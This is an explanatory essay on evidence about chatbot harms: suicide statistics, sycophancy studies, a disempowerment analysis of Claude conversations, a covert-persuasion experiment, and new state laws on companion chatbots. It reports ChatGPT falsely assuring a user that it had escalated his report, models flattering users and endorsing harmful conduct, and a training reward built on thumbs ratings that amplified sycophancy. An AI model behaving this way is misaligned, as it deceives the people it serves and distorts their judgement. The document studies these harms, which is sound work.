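The World Health Organization estimates that 727,000 people died by suicide in 2021, an age-adjusted rate of 8.9 per 100,000, according to IASP's *New WHO Suicide Data Reaffirms Urgent Need for Global Prevention Efforts* (2025). At 9 per 100,000, a group of 800 million people would have about 72,000 suicides a year, or 1,400 a week, even if chatbots had no effect on anyone. A group of 1.2 billion would have about 108,000 a year, or 2,100 a week.

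This estimate wrongly assumes that ChatGPT's users are representative of the world's population. The American suicide rate, for example, was 14.2 per 100,000 in 2022. Young children also lower the world rate because they hardly ever die by suicide, but they should not be using ChatGPT. The true figure could be well above or below 72,000, though it is certainly in the tens of thousands.

Sam Altman reached nearly the same number in a September 2025 interview with the broadcaster Tucker Carlson (transcript in The Singju Post, 2025). He reasoned that 15,000 people die by suicide each week and about a tenth of the world talks to ChatGPT, so about 1,500 people a week talk to it and then die by suicide. He added that they had probably talked to it about suicide, and that "we probably didn't save their lives".

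Both 1,400 and 1,500 come from multiplying the number of users by the ordinary suicide rate. They don't measure harm, since they would be the same whether ChatGPT caused suicides, prevented them or made no difference. The same method gives about 1,400 suicides a week among people born in the first five weeks of the year, who are also a tenth of humanity.

Altman guessed that these people had discussed suicide with ChatGPT. This arithmetic does not show that, and OpenAI's own estimate gives some reason to doubt it. In the suicide research described earlier, people with suicidal thoughts almost every day died at a rate of about 0.075 per cent a year, and high-risk psychiatric patients at about 1.1 per cent. If the 1.2 million users in OpenAI's estimate died at rates in that range, there would be between 17 and 250 deaths a week among them. Most of the 1,400 would then not have told ChatGPT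 about a plan that week, although some might have confided in it earlier or in words that the detection system missed.

### Why a real effect could stay hidden

More than a thousand users die by suicide each week, so some are certain to leave behind disturbing conversations, even if a chatbot's replies never changed what anyone did. A list of such cases, however long, therefore cannot prove that the number of suicides has risen.

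By the same arithmetic, a 1 per cent rise in suicides among 800 million users would mean about 720 more deaths a year, far more than all the publicly known cases together. This would add only a tenth of a per cent to the world's suicides. Global statistics are too poor to reveal so small a change, since only 86 of 183 countries have death registration that WHO considers good enough to use directly.

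American records are better, but the effect would be hard to see there too. *Suicide-Related Responses From AI Chatbots Through Application Programming Interfaces and Consumer-Facing Apps* reports that about 49,000 Americans died by suicide in 2023. *Generative AI Use and Depressive Symptoms Among US Adults* (Perlis, Gunning and colleagues, 2026) found that about a quarter of the adults surveyed in the spring of 2025 used AI at least once a week. If these users' risk of suicide is otherwise average, a 1 per cent rise in it would add roughly 130 deaths a year. Chance alone can easily move the yearly total by 200 in either direction, enough to hide that rise or a 1 per cent fall. The underlying rate also changes for other reasons, and rose 5 per cent between 2020 and 2022, almost entirely before ChatGPT existed.

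National figures can still rule out a very large effect. If weekly use doubled a person's risk of suicide, the United States would have about 12,000 more suicides a year, and its statisticians would almost certainly notice.

### Masley's argument about delusional users

In *Stories of AI turning users delusional don't make sense* (2025), the blogger Andy Masley applied similar reasoning to reports that chatbots were making people delusional. He estimated from rates of schizophrenia and bipolar disorder that up to 18 million people worldwide, or one in 444, are highly prone to religious delusions. At that rate, a billion weekly chatbot users would include 2.25 million such people. He then assumed, from a headline about "tens of thousands" of believers, that 10,000 users thought a chatbot was God, and found that number unsurprising given how many users were susceptible. He also suggested that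 groups of these believers had grown in April and May 2025 because ChatGPT's user numbers had doubled.

Masley admitted that his numbers were very rough. He also argued that people could find similar material through Google, and that ChatGPT endorsed wild claims only after a user worked hard to make it do so.

The calculation shows that coincidence could explain 10,000 believers, but chatbots could still have made every one of them worse. They would be one in 225 of the susceptible users. Those 2.25 million people, whom Masley treats as a reason to worry less, are also the users whom a sycophantic reply is most likely to harm, so their number equally measures how many people are at risk.

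The best reply to him is that the content of the logs can show influence that a count cannot. Steven Adler, who used to work on safety at OpenAI, read more than a million words of conversation between ChatGPT and Allan Brooks, one of the living plaintiffs in the coordinated cases. According to Adler's *Practical tips for reducing chatbot psychosis* (2025), ChatGPT led Brooks to believe that the world's fate was in his hands and that he had found critical weaknesses in the internet. When Brooks realised what had happened and wanted to report it, ChatGPT said it would escalate the conversation within OpenAI. Brooks doubted this and asked if it was true. ChatGPT said it was, but Adler writes that these statements were false.

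Brooks was checking a claim, not working hard to get that answer, and the reply gave him a false reason to believe the claim. Masley's short tests are also weak evidence about what happens over a month of conversation. *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination* cites a widely reported 2023 session with Microsoft's Bing chatbot, in which the disturbing replies came late.

Adler's evidence concerns one man, and Masley is right that we could not tell from even a thousand such logs whether delusions have become more common. But Masley goes too far in concluding that the stories are not worth worrying about, since he never compared chatbot users with similar people who did not use chatbots.

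### Evidence that chatbots prevent harm

Some users say a chatbot kept them alive. In a study published in 2024, Bethanie Maples and colleagues surveyed 1,006 students who used Replika, and 3 per cent reported that the chatbot had halted their suicidal thoughts. Altman told Carlson that he heard all day about lives that ChatGPT had saved.

These accounts call for the same caution as the lawsuits. A survey can't include anyone who had a similar conversation and then died. Because suicidal crises are often short, a person may also credit the chatbot with a recovery that would have happened anyway.

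Self-reports of harm have similar weaknesses. *Generative Artificial Intelligence Use and Adolescent Mental Health* describes a survey of 3,466 American adolescents in which 14.7 per cent said a chatbot had encouraged them to harm themselves and 13 per cent said one had encouraged suicidal thoughts. Some may have misread a reply or been describing a role-play. Comparing the 14.7 per cent with the 3 per cent from Replika cannot show whether chatbots do more harm than good, because the two surveys used different questions and different groups, and neither counted deaths.

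Randomised trials make users and non-users comparable by letting chance decide who gets the chatbot. The early trials were very small. Fulmer, Joerin and colleagues (2018), in *Using Psychological Artificial Intelligence (Tess) to Relieve Symptoms of Depression and Anxiety*, tested the therapy chatbot Tess on 75 students. In August 2026 they deleted a sentence that quoted Tess's replies. They explained in a 2026 *Correction* that they hadn't corrected the sentence because the seven-year period for keeping the data had passed.

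Researchers at Dartmouth College ran a more relevant trial in 2025. They gave some of 210 adults with mental health problems access to Therabot, a language model trained for therapy, and put the rest on a waiting list. Symptoms of depression fell more in the Therabot group. Less depression might well mean fewer suicides, but the trial was too small to show this. Even at the suicide rate of high-risk psychiatric patients, the expected number of suicides among 210 people in eight weeks is less than one.

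Therabot was also a specialised product, and staff monitored its conversations. *AI and Suicide Prevention* (2026) describes general chatbots such as ChatGPT as the default therapist for many people in crisis. The trial is good evidence that a language model can help people with depression under supervision, but much weaker evidence about how ChatGPT affects someone alone at night, as most of the people the lawsuits concern were.

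### The population studies of 2026

No published study appears to have compared suicide deaths among chatbot users with those among similar non-users. Two studies of depression, both by the same American team, come closest.

Perlis and colleagues surveyed 20,847 adults and found that 10.3 per cent used AI every day. Daily users had about 30 per cent higher odds of at least moderate depression, after adjusting for differences such as age and income. On a 27-point scale of symptoms, people who used AI once a day scored about one point higher than people who never used it. The link appeared for personal use but not for work or school. The team wrote that this pattern is as consistent with depressed people turning to AI as with chatbots making people depressed.

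The second study, *Emulated trial of artificial intelligence use and subsequent depressive outcomes* (Perlis, Gunning and colleagues, 2026), followed people over three rounds of a national survey. It analysed the data as if they came from a randomised trial, a method that tries to compare frequent users with otherwise similar people. Frequent users, who used AI several times a week or more, scored 0.18 points lower for depression at follow-up. The margin of error ran from 0.94 lower to 0.59 higher, so the result is consistent with no effect. It also suggests that much of the one-point gap in the other survey had a cause other than harm from AI, although the two studies defined heavy use differently.

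This is the best evidence so far that ordinary use does not make the average adult more depressed. It is less reassuring about suicide. Only 3,109 of the 19,099 participants returned for the follow-up, and people in a severe crisis may have been among the least likely to return. The data also end in January 2025, before OpenAI extended ChatGPT's memory and before most of the deaths in the lawsuits. Harm to one user in a thousand would barely change the average, and the team says it cannot rule out harm to vulnerable people.

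### Designs that could settle the question

The simplest design, an interrupted time series, compares what happened after an event with what the earlier trend predicted. *No turning point?* used this design to study suicides in Brazil during the Covid-19 pandemic. The method works best when the event has a clear starting date, but people took up chatbots over several years, during which much else changed.

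A staggered rollout gives a better comparison because it shows whether deaths change first in the places where the product arrived first. Hansen, Kannan and Zhang (2026), in *The Impact of Suicide Hotlines on Health*, used a related design to study 988, the short number for the American crisis line, introduced in July 2022. Before then, crisis centres in some states had left many more calls for other states to answer, and after the change these states had the largest increases in calls answered locally. If answering more local calls saved lives, suicides should have fallen most there. The researchers found no such fall, and their estimates were precise enough to rule out even a modest one in the short run.

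That result matters for chatbots because a common safeguard is to give the user a crisis line's number. It is a reason to test whether referrals prevent deaths before relying on them, though it does not show that calling is useless. The same study design could also be used to test the effects of chatbot features. When OpenAI extended ChatGPT's memory in April 2025, paying users got it before others, and much of Europe had to wait. Comparing countries would probably be fairer than comparing paying users with others, who differ in many ways.

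In August 2026 OpenAI began moving users into a more protective version of ChatGPT if its system judged them to be under 18 or they gave an age between 13 and 17, according to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026). Researchers could also compare people just under 18 with people just over 18, who are otherwise very similar. Turning 18 changes a person's schooling and legal rights too, so researchers could check that any gap between the groups was absent before August 2026. Few people die by suicide at exactly 17 or 18, so the study would have to count hospital visits for self-harm as well. The system's mistakes about age would make any real effect look smaller.

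Researchers could learn more about individuals by linking records of when people used a chatbot, with their consent, to hospital and death registers. They could then compare each person's weeks of heavy use with their weeks of light use, which removes differences between people, such as a long history of depression. But heavy use could still be a symptom of the crisis rather than its cause, as it could be in the cases of delusion. The companies hold the usage data, so no outside team can do such a study without their cooperation.

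The strongest design is to assign safeguards to users at random. A company could give half its users the current version and half a version with an additional protection, and an independent team could compare their outcomes. The table shows the smallest difference that such an experiment would have an 80% chance of detecting in a year if it counted only deaths. The last two rows use the death rates for high-risk patients and for people with almost daily suicidal thoughts.

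| Who takes part | Suicides expected in each half | Smallest difference detectable |
|---|---|---|
| All 800 million users | 36,000 | 2% |
| 1.2 million users with signs of suicidal planning, at the higher death rate | 6,600 | 5% |
| The same 1.2 million users, at the lower death rate | 450 | 19% |

Even an experiment on every user would probably miss a change of 1 per cent. But if chatbots do cause 720 deaths a year, many of them are probably among people who have told the chatbot about their plans. If all 720 were, they would make up at least 5 per cent of that group's suicides at the higher death rate, and most of the group's suicides at the lower one. An experiment on this group could then detect the effect of a safeguard that prevented all these deaths, though it would miss harm to people whose delusions never led them to mention suicide.

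Counting suicide attempts would also help, since WHO estimates that there may be more than 20 for each adult suicide. The experiment would not show what would happen without chatbots. Researchers could study that by paying randomly chosen people to stop using chatbots for a month, as others have done with social media, but they would learn more about mood than about deaths.

It would be unethical to give suicidal people a version of a chatbot believed to be worse. Releasing updates to users in random order avoids some of this difficulty. OpenAI estimated that its October 2025 update cut the rate of unsatisfactory replies about suicide and self-harm by 65 per cent. If a company cannot release such an update to everyone on the same day, it can choose at random who gets it first, then compare hospital visits for self-harm between users who have the update and those still waiting. An independent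 board could end the comparison as soon as one group was clearly doing better.

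## Small harms spread over many users

Deaths are hard to link to chatbots partly because they are rare, and other harms could escape notice because they are slight. A chatbot might leave millions of people a little less willing to apologise, or a little less happy with their friends, without giving any of them a reason to complain. This would be a diffuse harm, meaning a small loss to each of very many people. Developers can cause one quickly because the same model answers all their users.

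### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025 OpenAI released a new version of GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week. OpenAI acknowledged in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that the update made the model noticeably more sycophantic. It flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

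OpenAI uses several reward signals to score a model's replies in training. For this update it added one based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. It also changed how the model used memory and recent data. Each change had looked good on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

None of the tests before release specifically measured sycophancy. The model did well on fixed sets of questions, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought it "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI trusted the users' reactions and released it. The user trial was unlikely to catch the problem because it relied partly on the same thumbs ratings that had skewed the training. A man told he was right to storm out of a family dinner may well press thumbs-up, but his sister can't rate the reply.

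OpenAI changed the model's instructions late on Sunday 27 April. The next day it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. It promised to test for sycophancy in future and to let such problems block a release. There is no public estimate of how the update affected people during those few days.

Some users were fond of GPT-4o even without the update. OpenAI removed it in August 2025 but brought it back for paying subscribers after users protested, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026). The company retired it from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026, when, by OpenAI's (2026) count, only 0.1 per cent of users still chose it each day. That figure probably understates how many people liked it, since free users could no longer choose it. Other developers could still build products on it after it left ChatGPT.

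### How agreement affects judgement

Sycophancy extended beyond one bad update. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested how often 11 models, from companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, endorsed what a user had done or planned to do. One test used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask strangers whether they behaved badly. Forum users had judged all the writers of these posts to be in the wrong, but the models sided with the writer in 51 per cent of cases. The models also endorsed 47 per cent of the actions in a set of statements about lying, lawbreaking and other harmful conduct.

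The paper's main figure is that the models affirmed users' actions 49 per cent more often than people did. This seems to mean percentage points, because the human rate on the Reddit posts was zero, and a percentage increase can't be calculated from zero. On general requests for advice, people endorsed 39 per cent of actions and the models 48 points more, or about 87 per cent. These rates exclude replies that took no clear side. The typical model took a side on only 885 of the 3,027 general requests, so its high rate of agreement applies to less than a third of its replies.

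The researchers then ran three experiments with 2,405 people. (A preprint with the same title by Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) reported a figure of 50 per cent and two experiments with 1,604 people.) In the most realistic experiment, 800 people recalled a real conflict and discussed it for eight turns with a chatbot that the researchers had instructed to either endorse or disapprove of the person's behaviour. People whose chatbot endorsed their behaviour rated themselves about one point more "in the right" on a seven-point scale, and about half a point less willing to repair the relationship. They also trusted the chatbot more and were keener to use it again.

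The experiment had no neutral chatbot, so it cannot show how much of the gap came from flattery and how much from criticism. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge this, and say that people often took supposedly neutral replies as approval. A later team, including two of the same researchers, built a neutral version. In one of their experiments, with 1,099 people, participants did not blame the other person more, or consider that person's perspective less, after a single sycophantic conversation than after a neutral one. The questions were different, but the result suggests that criticism produced some of the original gap.

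That later team's main experiment is the best evidence on longer use. Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, studied 1,364 American adults for three weeks. Those with a chatbot had 12 conversations with it about personal problems. Over that time, people with the sycophantic version rated their satisfaction with their real social lives at 5.51 out of 7 on average, compared with 5.70 for the neutral version. This effect is too small to detect in a single user. If you picked one person at random from each group, the one with the sycophantic chatbot would be less satisfied about 56 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent if sycophancy made no difference.

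Ibrahim and colleagues found no effect of the sycophantic chatbot on how much time people spent with others, how humble they were about their opinions, or their general mood. They chose topics where agreement could do damage, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep, so ordinary use may have a smaller effect. But market pressure favours the sycophantic version. When 500 other people tried three unlabelled styles of chatbot, 54.6 per cent wanted to continue with the sycophantic one, mostly because it was easy to talk to and seemed to understand them.

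### Disempowerment in 1.5 million conversations

Experiments show what a sycophantic chatbot can do, but not how often real conversations go wrong. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, looked for the answer in 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude from one week in December 2025. The researchers came from Anthropic, the University of Toronto and a third research group. They call a person disempowered to the extent that their beliefs are false, their value judgements are not really their own, or their actions go against their values. A transcript seldom reveals what someone truly values, so the researchers mainly measured the potential for each kind of distortion. They used a Claude model to rate it:

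| Level | Beliefs about reality | Value judgements | Actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mild | Claude flatters the user or leaves a small error uncorrected | The user occasionally asks for its opinion on values | The user asks for direction on minor decisions |
| Moderate | It validates questionable beliefs or gives biased information | The user regularly asks it what is right or wrong | The user hands over some important decisions |
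| Severe | It confirms a delusion or makes up information | The user systematically leaves moral judgement to it | The user hands over many decisions in different areas of life |
| Share rated severe | 1 in 1,300 | 1 in 2,100 | 1 in 6,000 |

The severe rates for values and actions come from The Decoder. *How often do AI chatbots lead users down a harmful path?* (Orland, 2026) reports that between 1 in 50 and 1 in 70 conversations had at least mild potential for harm, depending on the type. Much of that is trivial, since failing to correct a wrong statistic counts as mild.

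The rates differed widely by subject. About 40 per cent of the conversations were about software, and fewer than 1 in 100 of those had moderate or severe potential of any type, compared with about 8 in 100 conversations about relationships and lifestyle. Someone who asks Claude about a quarrel with a partner therefore runs a much higher risk than the overall rates suggest. In a separate set of conversations that users had rated, those with moderate or severe potential got more thumbs-up than average, the same problem OpenAI had.

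The classifier is the study's main weakness. More than 95 per cent of its ratings were within one level of a human's, but that is fairly easy to achieve on a four-level scale. Rating a moderate conversation as severe would still count as being within one level. Because severe cases are rare, a few such mistakes could change their measured rate a lot. The researchers published their prompts, but Anthropic holds the conversations, so outsiders cannot repeat the analysis.

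Many readers misunderstood the rates. Mike Caulfield, a specialist in information literacy, complained that people took the paper to mean that one in 1,500 chatbot interactions ends in a psychotic break (Caulfield, in *"AI sycophancy" is not always harmful*). He partly blamed Futurism, which had written that one in 1,300 conversations "led to" reality distortion. Caulfield is right, because the 1 in 1,300 figure counts conversations in which Claude's replies might distort someone's beliefs. It includes conversations in which Claude made up information as well as the delusional ones described earlier.

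Sharma and colleagues also estimated how often harm seemed to have happened. In about 1 in 2,100 conversations (0.048 per cent), the user showed signs of having adopted a false belief, such as acting on it. In about 1 in 5,600 (0.018 per cent), the user showed signs of having acted against their own values, such as regret over sending a message that Claude had written. Neither figure is a rate of psychosis. The researchers think both are probably too low, because people who regret following a chatbot's advice may never tell it.

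Caulfield also argues that a chatbot that always corrected its users would be useless. He once described a film scene that was playing on his television, and an AI tool told him he was imagining it. By his own account he had not read the paper closely, but his objection applies to its moderate level, which includes failing to challenge a user's misperceptions. The objection is less convincing for the beliefs most often at risk of distortion, which concerned what other people were thinking, such as whether a partner was being manipulative. Claude cannot know this, so it should neither agree nor disagree, but it could point out that it has heard only one side.

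### Loneliness, dependence and loss of skill

Fifteen minutes with a chatbot can make people feel less lonely. In *Are AI Chatbots Harmful or Beneficial?*, Tappin describes an experiment in which people who talked to GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, reported about the same drop in loneliness as people who talked to an anonymous stranger online. People who watched YouTube or sat alone with their thoughts reported no such drop.

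The evidence on longer use is less encouraging but also less clear. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (2025) describes a four-week trial of ChatGPT with 981 people. The researchers randomly assigned whether people typed or spoke, and what kind of conversations they had. Personal conversations left people slightly lonelier than open-ended ones, but less dependent on the chatbot. More worryingly, the heaviest users ended up lonelier, more dependent and less sociable. But people chose how much to use the chatbot, so lonely people may have used it more. The trial also had no group without a chatbot.

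*Living with AI Companions* (2026) surveyed 1,182 Character.AI users, then surveyed them again about a year later. Continued companionship with a chatbot predicted lower well-being, apparently because those users interacted less with other people. The study covered a much longer period than any of the experiments, but only 439 people answered the second survey. The researchers adjusted for this statistically, but they couldn't know how the other 743 were doing. An unhappy year could also have led people both to withdraw from friends and to keep talking to a companion chatbot.

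The clearest evidence that chatbots can weaken a skill comes from schools. In 2025, Hamsa Bastani and colleagues published an experiment with nearly a thousand high-school students in Turkey. Students who practised mathematics with an ordinary chatbot solved 48 per cent more practice problems than students without one, but did 17 per cent worse in a later exam taken without chatbots. A version that gave hints instead of answers caused no significant loss, so the harm came from the chatbot's design and not from using AI as such.

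Sycophancy might also weaken skills, but the evidence is much thinner. *How AI sycophancy shapes learner autonomy in digitalized learning* reports that students who saw a chatbot as more sycophantic also depended on it more and managed their own studying less. These are only associations, and students who already studied badly might be more likely to use a chatbot that always agreed with them.

Losing a skill is not always harmful. Sharma and colleagues give the example of people who can no longer navigate by the stars but have GPS. Losing the ability to judge for oneself or to settle disagreements with other people matters more. None of these studies measured either ability over a long period.

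### Eight weeks of covert persuasion

A company could also use a chatbot to change its users' opinions without telling them. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested how well this works in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*. They built a chatbot service and recruited American voters to use it. After four weeks of normal use, they randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups. For one group, the chatbot had hidden instructions to argue against each person's view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject came up naturally. The other two groups used an ordinary version, and one of these groups finished with a single conversation in which a chatbot openly tried to change their minds.

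Eight weeks of covert argument moved support for a basic income of $1,500 a month by about 1 percentage point in the intended direction, with a margin of error from −1.6 to +3.7 points. The single open conversation moved it by 21 points. On a more sensitive scale that combined three questions, the covert effect was 0.034 standard deviations and the open effect was 0.36.

Covert persuasion failed partly because the subject rarely came up. The researchers had picked a topic that many conversations could naturally lead to, paid people to have ten conversations a week, and later added economic news and suggested questions. Even so, 40 per cent of the covert group never had a conversation that mentioned basic income. But that can't be the whole explanation. If the instructions affected only the other 60 per cent, the effect on them was about 0.057 standard deviations (0.034 ÷ 0.6), less than a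 sixth of the effect of the open conversation. A passing remark probably persuades less than a whole conversation about the subject.

This is good evidence against the fear that a chatbot could quietly turn its users against their own political views, at least within two months. It is less reassuring about sycophancy. A sycophantic chatbot isn't limited to one topic, because it can agree with almost anything users write about themselves. It also pushes people in the direction they already lean, while this chatbot argued against their views.

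### Compared with what?

Ben Tappin, who studies persuasion, thinks much of this research makes the wrong comparison. To know whether chatbots harm people, he argues, researchers have to compare them with what people would otherwise have done. Someone in a quarrel would probably have talked to a friend or partner, who might agree with them just as readily as a chatbot. Cheng's team instead compared the models with strangers and advice columnists, and in one experiment with a chatbot instructed to find the user's behaviour "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable". In other experiments Tappin describes, people who asked ChatGPT about crime rates and vaccine safety ended up better informed than people who looked nothing up, but no better informed than people who searched the web.

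Shaoshuai Meng of Peking University made a similar objection in a July 2026 letter to *Science*, according to Simanaitis (2026) in *Consequences of A.I. Sycophancy*. Cheng and her colleagues replied in *Social calibration of sycophantic AI* that people often treat a chatbot as a neutral outsider, so it is fair to compare it with outsiders who have no stake in the quarrel. Their findings also held when they compared the models with paid online workers. They agreed that nobody knows how the models would compare with close friends.

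The right comparison depends on the decision. A parent deciding whether a teenager should use a chatbot at all needs Tappin's comparison, which hardly anyone has made. A company deciding which version to release needs to compare the versions, because most people will use whichever one it chooses. Few people would have stopped using ChatGPT in April 2025 if OpenAI had held back its update. The experiment by Ibrahim and colleagues is more useful for a release decision than a comparison with friends.

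### What researchers have measured and what remains conjecture

A review of research on companion chatbots, *Human-like conversational agents as social partners*, separates risks that researchers have observed from those they infer from companies' incentives, which it treats as hypotheses to test. The same caution applies to ordinary chatbots:

| Possible harm | Status | What is still missing |
|---|---|---|
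| Chatbots agree too readily about users' own conduct | Measured in 11 models | Results for the models of late 2026 |
| Conversations that could distort beliefs, values or actions | Measured in Claude | Interviews with users, and data from other companies |
| Users feel more in the right and less willing to apologise | Inferred from single conversations | What they do in the following weeks |
| Users become less satisfied with friends and family | Inferred from a three-week experiment | Whether the effect grows or fades |
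| Students learn less when a chatbot gives them answers | Inferred from a short school experiment | Effects over years, and on adults |
| Covert argument changes political views | Measured as very small for one issue | Other issues, and effects over years |
| Long use causes dependence and replaces friends | Conjecture, based on correlations | A long trial with a group that uses no chatbot |
| Whole societies become worse at handling disagreement | Conjecture | Almost everything |

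Researchers could fill several of these gaps more easily than they could determine whether chatbots change the number of suicides. An experiment with about 400 people in each group would have an 80 per cent chance of detecting an effect as large as the drop in social satisfaction. A company with hundreds of millions of users could run such an experiment before every major update, if it asked people whether they liked the reply and, some weeks later, how their friendships were going. Even a precise measurement would not show how to add up millions of these small losses and weigh them against a death.

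## Laws and safeguards adopted after the deaths, and what they cost

Since 2025, California and New York have each passed two laws on chatbots, nine states have sued OpenAI, and chatbot companies have changed their products. Most of these measures aim to prevent rare severe harm, especially to children. They also have drawbacks, because a rule that stops a chatbot from encouraging suicide may also stop it from helping someone who has nobody else to talk to.

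### What the state laws require

The four laws differ in which systems they cover and in what the company running the chatbot, called the operator, must do when a user seems suicidal:

| Law | In force | Systems and users covered | Duty when a user seems suicidal | Who can enforce it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York, 2025 | November 2025 | AI companions, users of any age | Detect suicidal thoughts and refer the user to a crisis service | Attorney general, up to $15,000 a day |
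| California SB 243 | January 2026 | Companion chatbots, users of any age | Refer the user to a crisis service | Anyone injured by a violation, for at least $1,000 per violation |
| New York, 2026 | January 2027 | Almost any conversational AI, users under 18 | No new duty to respond, but a ban on replies that promote or facilitate suicide | Attorney general, up to $25,000 per violation |
| California SB 1119 | Mostly July 2027 | Companion chatbots, users under 18 | Refer the child, and in an imminent crisis alert a linked parent or offer a direct connection to a crisis line | Prosecutors, up to $15,000 per child, and children who suffer harm |

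SB 243, as published in LegiScan's *Companion chatbots* (2025), defines a companion chatbot by what it can do. The AI system must give "adaptive, human-like responses", be "capable of meeting a user's social needs" and be able to sustain a relationship over several conversations. The bill exempts customer service bots and some video game characters. The definition probably covers ChatGPT, even though OpenAI offers it as a general assistant.

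Operators must maintain and publish a protocol for preventing content about suicide and self-harm. From July 2027 they must also report each year how many times they referred users to a crisis service. Readers could easily misread that number, because the reports will not show what a chatbot wrote after each referral or whether anyone called. OpenAI says ChatGPT directed Adam Raine to seek help more than 100 times, so his conversations alone could have added 100 to its total.

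SB 1119, known as Adam's Law after Raine, goes much further for children. Under the text in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026), operators must assess the risks to children before releasing a new chatbot, and must determine users' ages or give everyone the children's protections. Unless a parent changes the settings, a child can chat for at most two hours a day and the chatbot cannot carry memories into later conversations, with some exceptions for those aged 16 and 17. Operators must also take reasonable steps to prevent romance, excessive flattery and replies, like several the Raines quote, that discourage a child from telling an adult about a danger.

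In a credible and imminent crisis, California's chatbot law lets an operator either alert a parent or connect the child to a crisis line, and the operator can alert a parent only if the family has linked its accounts. *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media* (Lecher, 2026) overstated this duty by reporting that operators will have to alert parents when a chatbot detects a threat of self-harm. If the operator learns that a child has died or seriously self-harmed because of the conversations, it must tell a parent where practicable and keep the relevant chats for at least three years. That should spare some families the struggle over evidence that many plaintiffs have faced.

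The law has other gaps. It deletes SB 243's duties toward known minors, including a reminder every three hours to take a break, and most of the replacements don't start until July 2027. New California laws normally take effect on 1 January, so children may have fewer protections in the first half of that year. Operators with revenue under $500 million need no independent audit until 2032, which will exempt many small companion apps. The law adds almost no protections for adults, although six of the eight people in the original petition to coordinate the California lawsuits were adults.

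OpenAI supported SB 1119. Its lobbyists had opposed a similar earlier bill, according to KQED's *OpenAI and Common Sense Media Partner on New Kids AI Safety Ballot*. Late amendments to SB 1119 narrowed when families could sue, Gizmodo reported, citing Politico. The final version requires a child to show actual harm from a breach of particular duties and has no minimum payment like the $1,000 in SB 243.

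### New York's limits on memory and emotional questions

New York's first law made it illegal to provide an AI companion without a protocol for detecting suicidal thoughts and referring the user to a crisis service (New York State Senate, *Prohibitions and requirements*, 2025). *New York’s AI Companion Safeguard Law Takes Effect* (Mitrani) describes the penalties. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the second law on 28 October 2026. It bans twelve "unsafe" features for minors, and the state can ask a court to shut down a chatbot that has them (Levy, *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids*, 2026).

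Some of the banned features, such as flattery, claims to be human and encouragement to keep conversations secret, closely match the allegations in the lawsuits. Two of the bans could backfire. One, in the New York State Senate's *Prohibition on Unsafe AI Companion Features for Minors* (2026), bars a chatbot from using anything a minor told it about their mental health more than twelve hours earlier. This would make it harder for a delusion to carry over from one conversation to the next. But the last suicide attempt that Adam Raine told ChatGPT about came a week before he died, so on a literal reading, the ban would have kept a chatbot from taking any of his attempts into account in his final conversation. California's law avoids this problem by exempting information needed for the child's safety.

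The other doubtful ban covers unprompted questions about a user's emotions that go beyond a direct response. If a teenager mentions, while asking about homework, that he has given his dog away and won't need his books next term, a good counsellor would ask how he is feeling, but a cautious company might train its chatbot not to. The attorney general can write regulations under the law and could use them to clarify that such questions are lawful.

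Business groups object to the law's breadth. It covers generative AI that gives "ongoing, adaptive responses", which describes nearly every chatbot. The Business Council of New York State argued that an earlier draft would in effect ban minors from essential tools, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Chatbots For Minors To Face New Restrictions in NY Bill*. The final law exempts systems that provide research or technical help, but only if they cannot respond on anything else.

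Washington and Oregon have also passed laws on AI companions and children, K-12 Dive reported. Congress has not passed one. *Senator Hawley's GUARD Act to Protect Kids from AI Chatbots Passes Committee* (2026), from the senator's office, describes a bill that would ban AI companions for minors and punish companies whose chatbots solicit minors to harm themselves. A Senate committee approved it unanimously in April 2026. The House passed its own package of child safety bills on 29 June, according to PYMNTS's *House Passes Bipartisan Children's Online Safety Package, but Senate Divide Clouds Prospects* (2026). Law360's *Senate Version Of Kids' Online Safety Legislation Clears Panel* reports that several senators called the House package "toothless". The two chambers still had no agreement in October, according to Roll Call's *Houchin looks to push kids social media ban in lame duck* (2026).

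### The suits by nine states

Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia followed Florida in suing OpenAI. Bernard and Hendrix write that these eight suits share lawyers and long identical passages, but each is in its own state's courts. Together with Florida's suit, they could lead to nine different rulings on much the same question.

The states allege that OpenAI misled the public about safety. They cite its app's age ratings of 12+ and 13+, its unfulfilled pledge to devote more computing power to safety research, and safeguards that they say are easy to get around. They also allege that OpenAI collected children's data without proper consent. No court has ruled on these allegations.

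A state suing over a deceptive claim generally does not have to prove why any particular person died, which is the hardest problem in the families' cases. It can also include harms too small for anyone to sue over individually, and these complaints list poor tax advice and damage to critical thinking alongside suicide and violence. But a company can fix a deceptive claim by changing the claim, without making the product safer. If OpenAI had plainly warned parents that its safeguards could fail in long conversations, the states' case would be weaker.

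### What the companies changed

In September 2025, a month after the Raines sued, OpenAI introduced parental controls. A parent who links accounts with a teenager can set hours when ChatGPT is unavailable, turn off its memory and receive an alert if the company's reviewers see signs of acute distress. These controls work only if the parent knows about the account and the teenager doesn't open another one. Teenagers in the families most likely to link accounts may also be the ones who would have told a parent about their distress anyway.

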